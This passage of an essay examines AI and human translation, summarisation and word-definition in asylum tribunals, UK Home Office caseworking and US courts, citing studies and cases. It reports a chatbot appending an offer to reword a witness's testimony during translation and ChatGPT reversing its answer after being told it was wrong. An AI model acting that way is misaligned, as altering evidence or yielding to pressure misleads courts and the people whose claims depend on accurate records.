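The best evidence about how tribunals treat translation problems mostly concerns human interpreters. *Cultural, linguistic and procedural barriers to access to justice* (Durdiyeva, 2026), published by the Public Law Project, a legal charity, analyses by theme 271 decisions of Britain's Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals on points of law from the First-tier Tribunal. The decisions were drawn at random from 4,080 issued in 2024 and 2025. The study also draws on six observed hearings and seven interviews.

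One appeal was partly about the word "beat". A man said in his statement that the mother of a young woman he was seeing had "beaten" her daughter, and the first judge counted this against him. The Upper Tribunal judge noted that "beat" need not mean a serious assault, and held that a nuance lost in interpretation should not damage the man's credibility. Many languages have a verb that is at least as broad, such as Arabic *ḍaraba*, which can describe a slap or a severe beating. An interpreter who hears such a verb must choose between "hit" and "beat", and either may be a fair translation. The first judge treated the severity as part of the man's evidence, but it may have come from the interpreter's choice of word.

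In another appeal, a man said he had been shot in the shoulder, but his doctor's notes recorded only a "traumatic injury". The first judge disbelieved him and rejected his explanation that a language barrier had affected the notes. The Upper Tribunal overturned that decision because of how the judge had assessed the man's credibility and the expert evidence. "Traumatic injury" correctly describes a gunshot wound, so the notes contradicted him only if a reader assumed the doctor would have recorded the cause.

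These two men succeeded, but others did not. A young Sudanese applicant complained that the interpreter at his age assessment hadn't understood his dialect and had wrongly said that his whole family lived in one tent. He hadn't objected at the time because he didn't know he could, and he had signed a form saying that he understood the interpreter. The judge dismissed the complaint as lacking substance. The Upper Tribunal said in *TS (interpreters) Eritrea* (2019) that an appeal tribunal will "usually be slow" to overturn a decision because of alleged interpreting errors at the hearing. Durdiyeva also found that judges may refuse to treat a disputed translation as unfair if the applicant's lawyer didn't ask about it during the hearing.

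Durdiyeva's study reports themes and examples instead of rates, so it can't show how often translation changes a result. It also leaves out everyone who never reached the Upper Tribunal, including people who never learned that an interpreter had changed their words. It does show that correcting a disputed word usually requires a lawyer who notices it early and a judge willing to listen.

### A letter translated by ChatGPT

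A First-tier Tribunal judge directly addressed AI translation in October 2026. *AA v SOSHD* (Lee, 2026) quotes the main passages of the decision. The appellant had submitted a letter in which a witness, YR, wrote that the two had been politically active together in Egypt and that the appellant was a "distinguished" member of the Muslim Brotherhood. YR first testified that he had written the letter with someone's help and that his daughter had translated it.

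The judge then noticed the letter's last sentence, which offered to adapt the text into a formal affidavit or give it "more neutral wording". YR explained that he had written the letter himself in Arabic, translated it with ChatGPT, and asked his daughter to check that the English had the same meaning. The judge thought it unfortunate that the appellant's solicitors had filed the letter without noticing the sentence.

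Because a person had been involved in the translation, the Home Office's representative didn't argue that it made the letter less reliable. He argued instead that YR's evidence went further than the appellant's own account of his political activity. The decision therefore doesn't settle how much weight a tribunal should give to AI translations, and First-tier decisions don't bind other judges anyway.

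The translation could still have mattered, because that argument compares two accounts. Arabic *mutamayyiz* can mean "distinguished", "outstanding" or just "distinctive". If YR used a word like that, ChatGPT's choice affected how far his description of the appellant seemed to go beyond the appellant's own. His daughter might reasonably have approved any of the three, because she was checking for mistakes and had no reason to compare the English with someone else's testimony.

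The stray sentence also shows that a general-purpose chatbot does not keep strictly to translation. YR asked for an English version of his letter, and the output ended with an offer to rewrite a witness's evidence. A solicitor who accepted "more neutral wording" would have changed the testimony, but the result might still have been recorded in the file as a translation.

### Interpreters are not telephones

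Human interpreters also change testimony, even when they get the facts right. The American linguist Susan Berk-Seligson collected more than 100 hours of recordings from US courts for her book *The Bilingual Courtroom*, and ran experiments in which mock jurors heard Spanish testimony with an English interpretation and rated the witness. *The impact of politeness in witness testimony* (Berk-Seligson, 2002) showed that an interpreter can alter how polite a witness sounds and so change the jurors' impression of that person. For instance, an interpreter might translate a witness's "No" as "No, sir".

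The Open University's *Exploring languages and cultures* summarises research in which jurors rated how convincing, competent, intelligent and trustworthy witnesses seemed. Politeness and formal English improved the ratings, while witnesses whose interpreters used the passive voice generally seemed less intelligent or trustworthy. Adding or removing a word such as "well" could change how certain a witness sounded. Less predictably, mock jurors in *Interpreting accent in the courtroom* found testimony more credible when the interpreter had a foreign accent. Asylum judges have more practice than mock jurors and may react less strongly, but they too depend on the interpreter's English.

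Although a written AI translation has no accent, its style can affect how credible a claimant seems. If a program turns a farmer's halting statement into polished English, a judge may find it more convincing. But the farmer may then sound like a different person at the hearing, when an interpreter reproduces the hesitations. One interpreter told Good that she found herself "brushing up" people's grammar so that nobody would blame her for their mistakes, then worried that they would sound disjointed on appeal and lose credibility.

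Institutions often overlook such choices because they think of interpreters as conduits who pass words along unchanged. Home Office rules tell interpreters to keep "as close to verbatim as English allows". A senior French asylum official compared the interpreter to the telephone on his desk. The interpreting scholar Cecilia Wadensjö objects that this treats the interpreter as a "disembodied mechanical device". Institutions hope for something close to such a device when they limit an AI to translation. Good adds that the conduit idea suits cross-examining lawyers, who want to keep control of ambiguous questions.

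The critics are right that interpreting requires judgment, but that doesn't mean interpreters should be free to use it however they like. Good describes a Farsi interpreter who cleared up confusion about Iranian dates but also "corrected" the lawyer's questions. Court interpreters in a New Zealand survey firmly rejected the idea that they should act as the applicant's helper. A narrow role protects the applicant from the interpreter's opinions, as long as someone else deals with the ambiguities.

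The *Guidelines for quality interpreting in judicial proceedings* (2026), from the Council of Europe's European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), turn this into a procedure. They state that courts should not expect interpreters to resolve unclear statements. The judge should ask the speaker to clarify, and the answer should go on the record. This is practical separation carried out by people, and it could have worked for *mi jefe* and perhaps for "beat". It would work less well for Avani, because an interpreter who thinks "September" is the obvious translation has no reason to flag the word.

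### Compared with what?

An excellent interpreter who asks about every ambiguity would probably serve an applicant better than current AI, but many applicants won't get one. An interpreter told Durdiyeva about many hearings in which the court's interpreter didn't speak the language at all and the applicant was too vulnerable to object. Judges sometimes ask interpreters for only "the gist" of what someone said. Durdiyeva saw one job offer that paid £64.71 for three hours in court. Kamil, a researcher, recorded a case at a Glasgow tribunal in which a Kurdish speaker noticed that the interpreter had got his words wrong only because he spoke some broken English.

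Some asylum seekers have no interpreter. Respond describes a Portuguese-speaking man from Brazil who spent months in US custody without language help or proper medical care. According to *Machine Translation at the Border*, the Department of Homeland Security has said it would provide human translators for asylum seekers with limited English, but it doesn't always do so. A detainee who needs to tell a guard about chest pain is much better off using a translation app immediately than waiting until the next week for a certified interpreter.

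Another advantage of AI translation is that people can check it later if the original is in writing. Mirkhail could find the false "we" because she had the documents. Spoken interpretation can't be checked this way unless somebody records both languages, as CEPEJ recommends where the law permits. A tribunal with such a recording could use a program for a second opinion on its interpreter. The program might have shown whether the Sudanese applicant said his family lived in one tent.

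Translation errors are most dangerous when AI translates a personal statement, nobody who knows both languages reads the result, and an official later compares it word for word with an interview. The applicant can't see the mistake, and the official has no reason to suspect one. Human translation carries the same risk, but AI is cheap enough that lawyers and agencies may use it in place of a paid translator, as well as in cases that would otherwise have had no translation.

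Under CEPEJ's rules for emergencies, a court that can't find a qualified interpreter may use a bilingual member of the community, but it should check that person's language skills and independence, keep the questions short, and record the exchange if the law allows. An asylum office that has to rely on AI could reasonably take similar precautions. It could keep the original with the translation, tell everyone that a machine produced the translation, and ask the applicant about any apparent contradiction before relying on it. Durdiyeva similarly recommends that decision-makers be slow to hold minor inconsistencies against people who spoke through a human interpreter.

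Researchers could test whether AI adds more or fewer contradictions to translated testimony than human interpreters do. They could take recorded interviews in several languages and have each one translated by a leading model, by an interpreter typical of those tribunals hire, and by a highly qualified interpreter. Bilingual experts would then count the contradictions that appear in the English but not in the original. To measure the effect on decisions, the researchers could also give the different versions to experienced caseworkers and see how many of their decisions change.

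## Judges who ask a language model what a word means

Looking up one English word seems a much smaller job than translating a statement, which means replacing all of its words, and American judges do it constantly. Many of them follow the ordinary-meaning rule, under which a word in a law or contract has its everyday sense unless the text shows that the writer meant something special. On that view, the meaning of *landscaping* is a fact about how people talk. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested in court that the most useful way to settle such questions would be to poll 100 ordinary speakers of English. Language models learn from hundreds of billions of words that people have written, so a judge might hope to get the result of that poll by asking one.

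### The trampoline

James Snell, a contractor, installed a ground-level trampoline in a family's back yard, in a pit with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden cap. A child later got hurt there, and Snell wanted his insurer to cover the lawsuit. His policy covered "landscaping" but didn't define the word. The trial judge compared several dictionary definitions and decided the job wasn't landscaping. On appeal, in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (2024) also ruled against Snell, but because he had said on his insurance application that he didn't build or erect recreational or playground equipment, and Alabama law treats the application as part of the policy.

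One of the appeal judges, Kevin Newsom, had already spent hours on the word "landscaping", as he described in a separate opinion. Dictionaries hadn't helped him much. Webster's defined landscaping as changing a natural landscape "by altering the plant cover", which would exclude a trampoline. Snell's lawyers had cited Wikipedia's "any activity that modifies the visible features of an area of land", which would include one. Newsom couldn't find a test that fitted his own sense of the word. Requiring landscaping to be natural would exclude walkways and accent lights, and requiring it to improve a yard's appearance would exclude regrading the ground to stop a basement from flooding. In photographs, Snell's work didn't look like landscaping to him, but he couldn't say why.

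Newsom's clerk then asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The answer described altering the visible features of an area for "aesthetic or practical purposes", with examples such as planting trees and installing paths, fences and water features. They also asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping, and the answer was yes. Google's Bard gave a similar definition, but its answer about the trampoline was that it depended on how broadly one defined the word and was a matter of opinion, with "no right or wrong answer".

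Newsom proposed that judges consider using models as one aid among several, mainly because the training data, which ranges from novels and dissertations to gossip and comment threads, reflects how ordinary people write. Models can also use context to distinguish a baseball bat from the animal, and they cost little or nothing to consult. He thought surveys of the public were "wildly impractical" for courts, and noted the criticism that people who compile searchable collections of texts have too much discretion over what to include.

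Newsom took several objections seriously. Models sometimes invent facts, though he thought this less of a danger with a general question about a word. They learn little from people whose speech never reaches the internet, and those people may more often be poor or rural. A lawyer could keep rewording a question until the answer was favourable, but lawyers can already pick whichever dictionary suits their case. Newsom recommended that judges publish their questions and the full answers, as he had done, and insisted that no judge should mechanically apply a model's definition to a case.

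### Thirty answers about restraint

Newsom returned to the idea in September 2024, in the case of Joseph Deleon, who had pointed a gun at a cashier across a shop counter, taken money and stamps, and left within about a minute. As far as the record shows, he never touched the cashier. The federal sentencing guidelines call for a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" anyone. Judge Rosenbaum (2024), in *United States of America versus Joseph Deleon*, wrote for the court that its earlier decisions required the increase, because they applied it whenever a robber left victims "no alternative but compliance".

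In a separate opinion, Rosenbaum explained that she would have decided the other way without those precedents. She looked up "restrain" and "physically", put the definitions together, and concluded that the restraint had to act on the body and not only on the mind. Newsom thought this was about right. But dictionaries rarely define whole phrases, so he asked ChatGPT and Claude what "physically restrained" ordinarily means. Both described limiting someone's movement by force or with a device.

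Then he asked Claude the same question again and got a slightly different answer. This worried him, since a printed dictionary doesn't change within seconds. So he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the question ten times each, opening a new chat every time. The wording and the examples varied, but the answers had a common core of bodily contact or a physical object, such as someone's hands, handcuffs or a locked room.

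Newsom gave two explanations for the variation. The technical one was that the chatbots probably ran at a temperature above zero, which lets the wording vary. The other was that people's answers vary too. If he asked strangers on the street to define the phrase, each would word it a little differently, and what their answers had in common would be its ordinary meaning.

Ten answers from one model are less like answers from ten strangers than they seem. How much they differ depends partly on the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, which a company chooses for reasons unrelated to how much English speakers disagree. At a temperature of zero, a model would give nearly the same answer every time, even about a word whose meaning divided the public evenly.

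The chatbots' answers didn't affect the result of either case, because Snell lost on his insurance application and Deleon lost on precedent. But Newsom had been working on the meaning of "landscaping" before he knew the application would settle the case. Without the application, ChatGPT's yes would have been evidence against the trial judge's ruling in a dispute over who pays for a child's injuries.

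### What a definition leaves open

The models understood these words well, unlike the rare drug names in Galen. The judgment came in before and after the lookup.

Somebody first has to choose which words to look up. The court decided Snell's case on the phrase "recreational or playground equipment", which Newsom didn't ask the chatbots about.

Someone also has to describe the facts to the model. Bard's examples of landscaping projects included building a retaining wall, which Snell had done. The Oxford dictionary's definition included adding ornamental features, which could describe the decorative wooden cap, and the lawsuit alleged that the child was hurt on the cap. Snell's lawyer would therefore want to ask whether decorative wooden edging is landscaping, while the insurer's lawyer would ask about trampolines, and both would be describing the same job accurately.

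The answer may also depend on context missing from the question. When Newsom's office asked for the ordinary meaning of "toboggan", ChatGPT described only a sled. Merriam-Webster also lists a knitted cap, a sense it marks as mainly Southern and Midland. If a clothing shop in Georgia insured its stock of toboggans, a judge who relied on ChatGPT's answer would be thinking about the wrong object. A more detailed question might have produced the cap, but only a judge who suspected a second meaning would know to ask it.

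The largest step is from a word's typical uses to its limits. ChatGPT's definition of landscaping fits tree planting and garden paths, but taken literally it also covers building a garage, because that changes the visible features of a yard for a practical purpose. Few people would call that landscaping. Newsom later decided that he should have asked only for the word's general meaning, since applying it to the facts was the judge's job. That is a sensible division of labour, but the general meaning was little more help than the dictionaries had been, because the dispute was not about a typical use such as planting trees.

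The 30 definitions of "physically restrained" have the same limitation. Four of Claude's ten answers included blocking someone's path. A prosecutor could argue that pointing a gun across a counter blocks someone's path, and Deleon's lawyer could reply that the phrase refers to standing in the way. Another answer, from an OpenAI model with its temperature set to zero, favoured Deleon more clearly because it excluded "verbal commands or psychological tactics". None of the answers from ChatGPT or Claude mentioned guns.

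Even a perfect poll would leave the court with a decision to make. Let *s*(*x*) be the share of English speakers who would call some activity *x* landscaping. To get a yes or a no, the court needs a cutoff, *t*:

*x* is landscaping if *s*(*x*) ≥ *t*

For planting trees, *s* is close to 1, so the cutoff hardly matters. But if 45% of people would say yes to the trampoline, a court that required a majority would rule for the insurer. Another court might call the word ambiguous and rule for Snell, because American courts commonly read ambiguous insurance policies against the insurer. The poll measures usage, but choosing a rule for when the public is divided requires a value judgment about who should bear the consequences of unclear wording. Canadian and European judges faced a similar choice when two versions of a law conflicted.

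### Asking the same question in different ways

Newsom's 30 queries were a small experiment, and researchers have since run larger ones. Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert put the trampoline question to ChatGPT 100 times. According to Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, 68 answers were a plain yes. Another 18 were that it could be landscaping, though not in the traditional sense, and 14 that it could be under certain conditions. If the answers are independent, a lawyer who wants a qualified one has a good chance of getting it within five attempts:

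1 − 0.68⁵ ≈ 0.85

The lawyer could then truthfully present that one answer to the court. Lee and Egbert also told ChatGPT that its "yes" was wrong and repeated the question. It then answered that landscaping typically does not include installing an in-ground trampoline.

Waldon and colleagues tested whether someone following good practice, by asking repeatedly and not arguing with the chatbot, could still get a biased answer. They used Ministral 8B, a small open model, with a low temperature and a fixed random seed so that others could reproduce every answer. They started from Newsom's exact questions and found that slight changes, of a kind a judge might make without noticing, could reverse the result. Because they were looking for reversals and tested only two terms on one small model, their experiment shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

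In a broader experiment, described by Purushothama and colleagues, Jonathan Choi took five contract disputes from a paper that had favoured using language models and had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each. Several models then chose between two readings of the contract, and the probabilities they gave each reading varied considerably with the phrasing. But some paraphrases changed the wording a lot, so part of the variation may reflect real differences between the questions.

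Purushothama and colleagues tried to vary the wording of a question while keeping its content fixed. They gave 15 models 138 short scenarios based on real insurance policies and asked, in nine different ways, whether the person was covered. In one scenario, a driver's policy covers accessories "while in or on the car", and a crash damages his satellite navigation system. Some versions of the question only swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", while others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the person was covered.

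Of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, only nine produced the same judgment under all nine phrasings. Three models gave the same answer to every scenario when asked the basic yes-or-no question. The test was harsh, because some phrasings confuse people too, such as asking whether the model disagreed that John was *not* covered. But even without the four most disruptive phrasings, a model's judgments were the same across the remaining phrasings only a third of the time.

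The researchers also compared the models with people. An earlier study had collected answers from more than 1,300 native English speakers in the US, about 30 for each scenario. For each model, Purushothama and colleagues calculated the difference between the probabilities of the two answers:

Δ = P(covered) − P(not covered)

They then used Δ to predict what most people had said, choosing the phrasing and cutoff that suited each model. The table shows the results for three of the models and the score for always answering "covered".

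| Model | Scenarios with the same judgment under at least 7 of 9 phrasings | Human majority predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 125 of 138 | 83% |
| Llama 70B, instruction-tuned | 80 of 138 | 79% |
| Ministral 8B, instruction-tuned | 49 of 138 | 69% |
| Always "covered" | n/a | 61% |

GPT-4 was much steadier than the headline figure of nine in 2,070 suggests. Its answers still differed from the majority view in about one scenario in six, even with a cutoff chosen to fit the human answers.

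One of its misses shows how much it can matter which words a model is asked to interpret. A sculptor fills an upstairs bathtub with paint to dip her work in. The tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from "an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured covering her, but only 17% of people did. The prompt had told the model to consider how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source", and a bathtub is plainly inside the house. Most people probably rejected the claim because paint isn't water. If so, the researchers asked about the wrong phrase, and GPT-4 may have understood that phrase correctly.

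### Stable answers and human answers

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models are steadier. Purushothama and colleagues report that a 2026 follow-up by Petersen and others tested GPT-5 on similar scenarios. With reasoning mode on, its answers changed relatively little when the phrasing changed, but they still didn't match people's answers well. Getting the same answer repeatedly can therefore reassure a judge that the model is consistent, but it doesn't show that the public would agree with the model.

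A study by Eric Martínez is more favourable to the models. It compared GPT-4 with judges, lawyers and laypeople on real American cases about ordinary meaning. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople in 78% of the cases, and in 83% of those where the majority was clear. Martínez concluded that models can track the public's view at least as reliably as the courts do. Purushothama and colleagues, who found a similar rate, reply that judges should hesitate to trust a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time and gives no reliable warning when it is.

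The two sides are comparing the models with different things. Without a model, a judge often relies on intuition, and Waldon and colleagues cite experiments in which people overestimated how many others shared their reading of a contract. A model that does as well as the courts could be a useful check on that. But it is a poor substitute for asking people, which is less impractical than Newsom thought. Researchers recruited those 1,300 participants online, and a court or a party could do the same. With 400 respondents, the margin of error is about five percentage points:

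1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) ≈ 0.05

Somebody would still have to word the question, and each side would have a preferred wording.

People in the insurance study could also answer "can't decide", while the models had to choose yes or no. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes a test that allows a third answer. Like the study, the test uses 138 insurance questions, and the correct answer is "it's ambiguous" when the people who labelled a question disagreed strongly. A court that wanted a model to hand over difficult cases would need it to do well on those ambiguous questions.

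### Compared with a printed dictionary

A fair test of Newsom's proposal has to compare it with dictionaries, which judges use now and whose editors also make choices. Merriam-Webster's editors read published material for a couple of hours a day and mark interesting uses for a database of more than 70 million words. A definer then decides which senses to include and how to word them. Newsom cites a warning from Justice Antonin Scalia and the lexicographer Bryan Garner that two editors may have put a dictionary together hastily and cheaply. Judges choose among the published definitions, and Newsom admits that they seldom explain their choice.

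He suggests a model might involve less discretion than this, since anyone can query it repeatedly and a judge can publish every exchange. Waldon and colleagues accept that judges can misuse dictionaries, but doubt that chatbots are more transparent. A company can change a chatbot's hidden instructions without telling users, and some chatbots draw on a user's earlier conversations. Google had already replaced Bard with Gemini by the time Newsom's opinion in *Snell* came out, so readers couldn't repeat the Bard half of his experiment, though they can still check the 2014 edition of Merriam-Webster's that he cited.

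A court could solve much of this by using an open model and recording its version, settings and random seed, as Waldon and colleagues recommend. Publishing the questions is a weaker safeguard, because readers can't see the ones a judge tried and left out. It would help if both parties agreed on the wording before anyone saw an answer.

Chatbots may also be less independent of dictionaries than they seem. Purushothama and colleagues think that a model asked what a word means probably draws on what people have written *about* words, in dictionaries, textbooks and online forums. That is different from measuring how people use words, and Waldon and colleagues point out that the two can conflict. A model might give a low probability to the phrase "landscaping work such as installing recreational equipment", which suggests that people rarely write such things, and still answer yes when asked whether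 that work counts as landscaping. If chatbots do answer this way, Newsom's best argument, the enormous range of ordinary writing in the training data, supports measuring how people use words, which he didn't do.

Printed dictionaries also have the advantage of listing a word's senses side by side. A judge who looks up "toboggan" to read about sleds will probably notice that the word can also mean a cap.

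### What courts have done since

American lawyers still treat *Snell* as the leading example. Miller (2025), in *Extraordinary Meaning*, argued that practical problems made widespread use undesirable for now, but expected the practice to grow and recommended ways to improve it. Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* called Newsom's opinion "remarkable" and "lucid", and described language models as useful but subject to error and bias.

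A later case, *Ross v. United States*, shows how easily the practice can spread beyond definitions. The case was about a dog left in a hot car, and a dissenting judge on the District of Columbia's highest court cited ChatGPT as evidence of what people commonly know about that danger, not of what a word means. Vaquill's *Can AI Interpret Statutes?*, an article from a legal software company, nevertheless cites the dissent as evidence that judges on that court now disagree about the technology. Judges elsewhere have gone further and used chatbots to interpret the law. Waldon and colleagues list Colombia, India and Pakistan among the countries where this has happened.

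Waldon and colleagues want judges to ask chatbots for arguments they may have overlooked, rather than for a word's ordinary meaning. In Snell's case, a judge could have asked for the best reasons for and against counting the trampoline as landscaping. A judge can assess an argument on its merits, whatever its source, but can trust a bare yes only as far as the model is reliable. Asking for arguments has this advantage even though it gives the model a broader task than looking up a word, and so seems to go against the idea of scoping.

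## Reference lookup in asylum policy search and on digital maps

Finding a document seems to involve even less interpretation than defining a word, because people can read the document for themselves. The UK Home Office uses similar reasoning to justify two AI tools. Asylum Policy Search finds and summarises official notes about the countries people have fled. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses transcripts of asylum interviews, which often depend on an interpreter. The transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) quotes a Home Office spokesperson as saying that the tools help caseworkers in "navigating interview records and policy information" and don't decide claims.

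### What the pilots measured

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes small trials held between May and December 2024. The summariser had two eight-week trials, with 60 caseworkers using it in the first and 45 in the second. Each trial had a comparison group of 15. In the search trial, 50 caseworkers used the tool and 30 didn't. The Home Office chose offices by availability rather than as a representative sample, and caseworkers logged their own cases.

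| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses used | 26 | 39 |
| Respondents who would keep using it | 65% | 54% |

The 23 minutes was a 32% saving, which implies that caseworkers reviewed a transcript in about 49 minutes instead of 72. The search tool saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 minutes while caseworkers wrote the decision.

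Specialists read every interview summary before any caseworker saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the rest of the trial tested only the summaries that passed this check. Even so, 23% of respondents weren't fully confident in the summaries they received, and only 42% thought the summaries contained the right amount of information.

Nobody reported an error rate for the search tool. The Home Office instead asked users whether they trusted it, and 79% were confident that it represented the policy notes accurately. Two users (5%) were not confident.

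Quality reviewers also sampled decisions from both groups and upheld a similar share, which the Home Office took as a sign that the tools had neither helped nor harmed. But the evaluation didn't count the important facts the summaries left out, or test whether caseworkers would have decided the same claim differently without the summaries. Caseworkers said in interviews that the summaries hadn't influenced their decisions, but this is weak evidence because people often don't notice such influence.

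In a legal opinion, Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), three barristers question how the summariser can save time if caseworkers still read everything. Checking a summary against the whole transcript would use up most of the 23 minutes, so the barristers suspect that caseworkers rely on the summary. This is plausible but not certain, because some caseworkers used the summary to refresh their memory, and people read a transcript faster when they already know the outline. However, the trial summaries gave no references to the transcript, so a caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search for its source.

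### After the rollout

All asylum caseworkers got the search tool in July 2025 and the summariser in April 2026. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, based on a six-month investigation, reports that both use GPT-4o, an old model by the standards of late 2026.

The summaries no longer go through a specialist first. According to EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, Home Office specialists checked 203 of them between April and July 2026, and 22% failed. The specialists reviewed 56 summaries a second time, and 30 of those failed. Open Rights Group contrasts these results with the 9% in the pilot, but acknowledges that it doesn't know exactly how the specialists tested for failure, so the figures may not be comparable. The sample also covered only about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases.

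*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the department's explanation that a summary fails if it isn't useful for getting to know the case or scores badly for factual consistency. The marking form also has reviewers score relevance, which includes whether the summary omitted the most important facts, but a low relevance score can't fail a summary by itself. A summary that never mentions a beating in police custody could pass if everything in it was accurate and the reviewer still found it useful.

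The search tool gets less scrutiny. A minister confirmed in August 2026 that the Home Office had stopped testing it. Alsherif and Deen (2026) add in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that caseworkers don't have to verify either tool's output against the original documents. Ministers reply that caseworkers still read all the evidence and that a monthly quality check covers this. Illingworth points out that the check doesn't include the summary.

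Applicants can correct the transcript of their interview, but the Home Office doesn't tell them that AI summarised it or show them the summary. The barristers concluded that this secrecy is likely to be unlawful, though their opinion doesn't bind any court. The group that commissioned the opinion wants the Home Office to suspend both tools. In October 2026 the independent inspector of borders and immigration was considering an investigation. Open Rights Group also found that the Home Office had made about 42% fewer initial decisions a month since April than in the same period of 2025, though staffing and policy affect that number too.

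### How a search decides what is relevant

Some selection happens before anyone types a question. The Home Office's *CPIN Purpose methodology and use* explains that its country notes contain evidence about conditions there and an "Assessment" section with general policy guidance. Officials have therefore already chosen the evidence and drawn conclusions from it. In an answer to Parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), a minister said that the tool finds and summarises notes "directly relevant" to the caseworker's query. The Home Office hasn't explained how the tool judges relevance, but a typical AI search system works in five steps:

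1. **Query.** The caseworker types a question. "Do the police protect women?" and "Do the police turn women away?" cover the same subject but resemble different passages.
2. **Retrieval.** The program has already divided the documents into passages. Using an embedding model, as in the Pali audit, it looks for passages whose numbers are similar to the question's.
3. **Ranking.** It sorts the passages by similarity and keeps the top few.
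4. **Extraction.** A language model picks out the statements in those passages that seem to answer the question.
5. **Summary.** The model combines them into a short answer, leaving out whatever seems minor.

A common measure of similarity between a question *q* and a passage *p* is:

similarity = (*q* · *p*) / (‖*q*‖ × ‖*p*‖)

The score is highest when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, which usually means the texts are about similar things. Asylum law uses a different standard. The barristers quote a judge who said decision-makers must "take everything material into account", meaning everything that could affect the claim. The passage that settles a claim may be worded quite differently from the question, and passages that closely resemble the question may have little bearing on the claim.

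Suppose a woman from a provincial town has fled a violent husband, and the caseworker asks whether the police in her country protect women. Two reports disagree. One comes from a government delegation that visited the capital, the other from a women's charity that works in the provinces. The search tool gives their passages these invented scores:

| Passage | Report | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Police opened a domestic violence unit in 2024 | Delegation | 0.86 |
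| The unit accepts complaints from women directly | Delegation | 0.84 |
| Its officers receive special training | Delegation | 0.82 |
| In provincial towns, officers usually send wives home | Charity | 0.81 |
| Women who complain again are sometimes detained | Charity | 0.77 |

If the program keeps three passages, the caseworker reads that the police have a trained domestic violence unit that accepts complaints from women. The caseworker would also learn that officers in towns like the applicant's send women back to their husbands if the program kept five. An auditor who compared the shorter answer with its three passages would find no mistake. The crucial passage missed the cutoff by 0.01. The engineer who set the limit at three may have been thinking about speed or cost.

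A better design might show the best passage from each report and flag the conflict. Someone would still have to decide whether a delegation's two-day visit deserves the same space as ten years of the charity's work. The Home Office says caseworkers need to access the full country note. A caseworker who opens it may find both reports, but it is a long document, and they may still miss the paragraph that the answer left out.

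### How much selection and order influence people

The best-known experiments on ranking are from 2015. In *The Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME) and Its Possible Impact on the Outcomes of Elections*, the psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson tested 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. In the largest American experiment, 2,100 people used a mock search engine to read about the candidates in an Australian election. They all had access to the same 30 web pages, but some saw the pages favouring one candidate first. Epstein and Robertson measured the effect as:

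shift = (*p*′ − *p*) / *p*

Here *p* is the number of people in the biased groups who supported the favoured candidate before searching, and *p*′ is the number who did so afterwards. The shift was 37.1%, so for every 100 supporters beforehand there were about 137 afterwards. In some versions, a page favouring the other candidate was placed near the top to disguise the bias, and people in those versions showed no awareness of the bias. The caseworkers' belief that the summaries hadn't influenced them is therefore weak evidence that they weren't influenced.

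The Americans knew almost nothing about Australian politics and had no stake in the result. Among Indian voters during their own 2014 national election, the shift was only about 10%. A 2017 follow-up by Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues reproduced the original effect, with a shift of 39.0%. Warning people that the ranking was biased reduced the shift to 22.1%, and a more detailed warning reduced it to 13.8%. Only alternating between pages that favoured each candidate eliminated the shift.

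The order of search results may matter mainly because it affects which ones people read. In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws and colleagues (2021) gave people with mild opinions a balanced set of results on a debated topic and varied the ranking. Their attitudes changed by similar amounts whichever side came first. Further analysis suggested that people moved towards the majority view among the pages they opened. If so, AI summaries could have more influence than ranked lists, because a reader can scroll down to the fourth result in a list but can't tell from a summary of three passages that there was a fourth.

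People don't often open the sources cited in an AI summary. The Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to Google pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. The summaries may not have caused the difference, because the study was observational and Google may show summaries mostly for questions that need less reading.

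*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa et al., 2025) found that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading an AI summary of a review than after reading the original. The models tested changed the sentiment of the original text in about a quarter of cases. Choosing a product has much lower stakes than judging an asylum claim, and a trained caseworker has legal duties that a shopper doesn't. But the experiment shows that condensing a text can change a decision without adding evidence.

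References can reassure even readers who don't use them. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) found that adding links and citations made people trust AI answers more, even when the links were wrong. An asylum office that added references to its summaries would make them easier to check, but it should then record how often caseworkers follow the references.

### A sea with two names

Karnofsky used Google Maps as his example of a safe tool. Someone looking at a stretch of water on it reads the name from a label, which involves no summary and hardly any ranking. But some places have no name that every government accepts.

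In January 2025 President Trump ordered the US government to start using the name "Gulf of America" for the Gulf of Mexico. Google said it follows official government sources when names change, and it updated its map in February after the US government changed its database of place names. Users in the United States now see "Gulf of America", and users in Mexico see "Gulf of Mexico". In other countries the label is "Gulf of Mexico (Gulf of America)".

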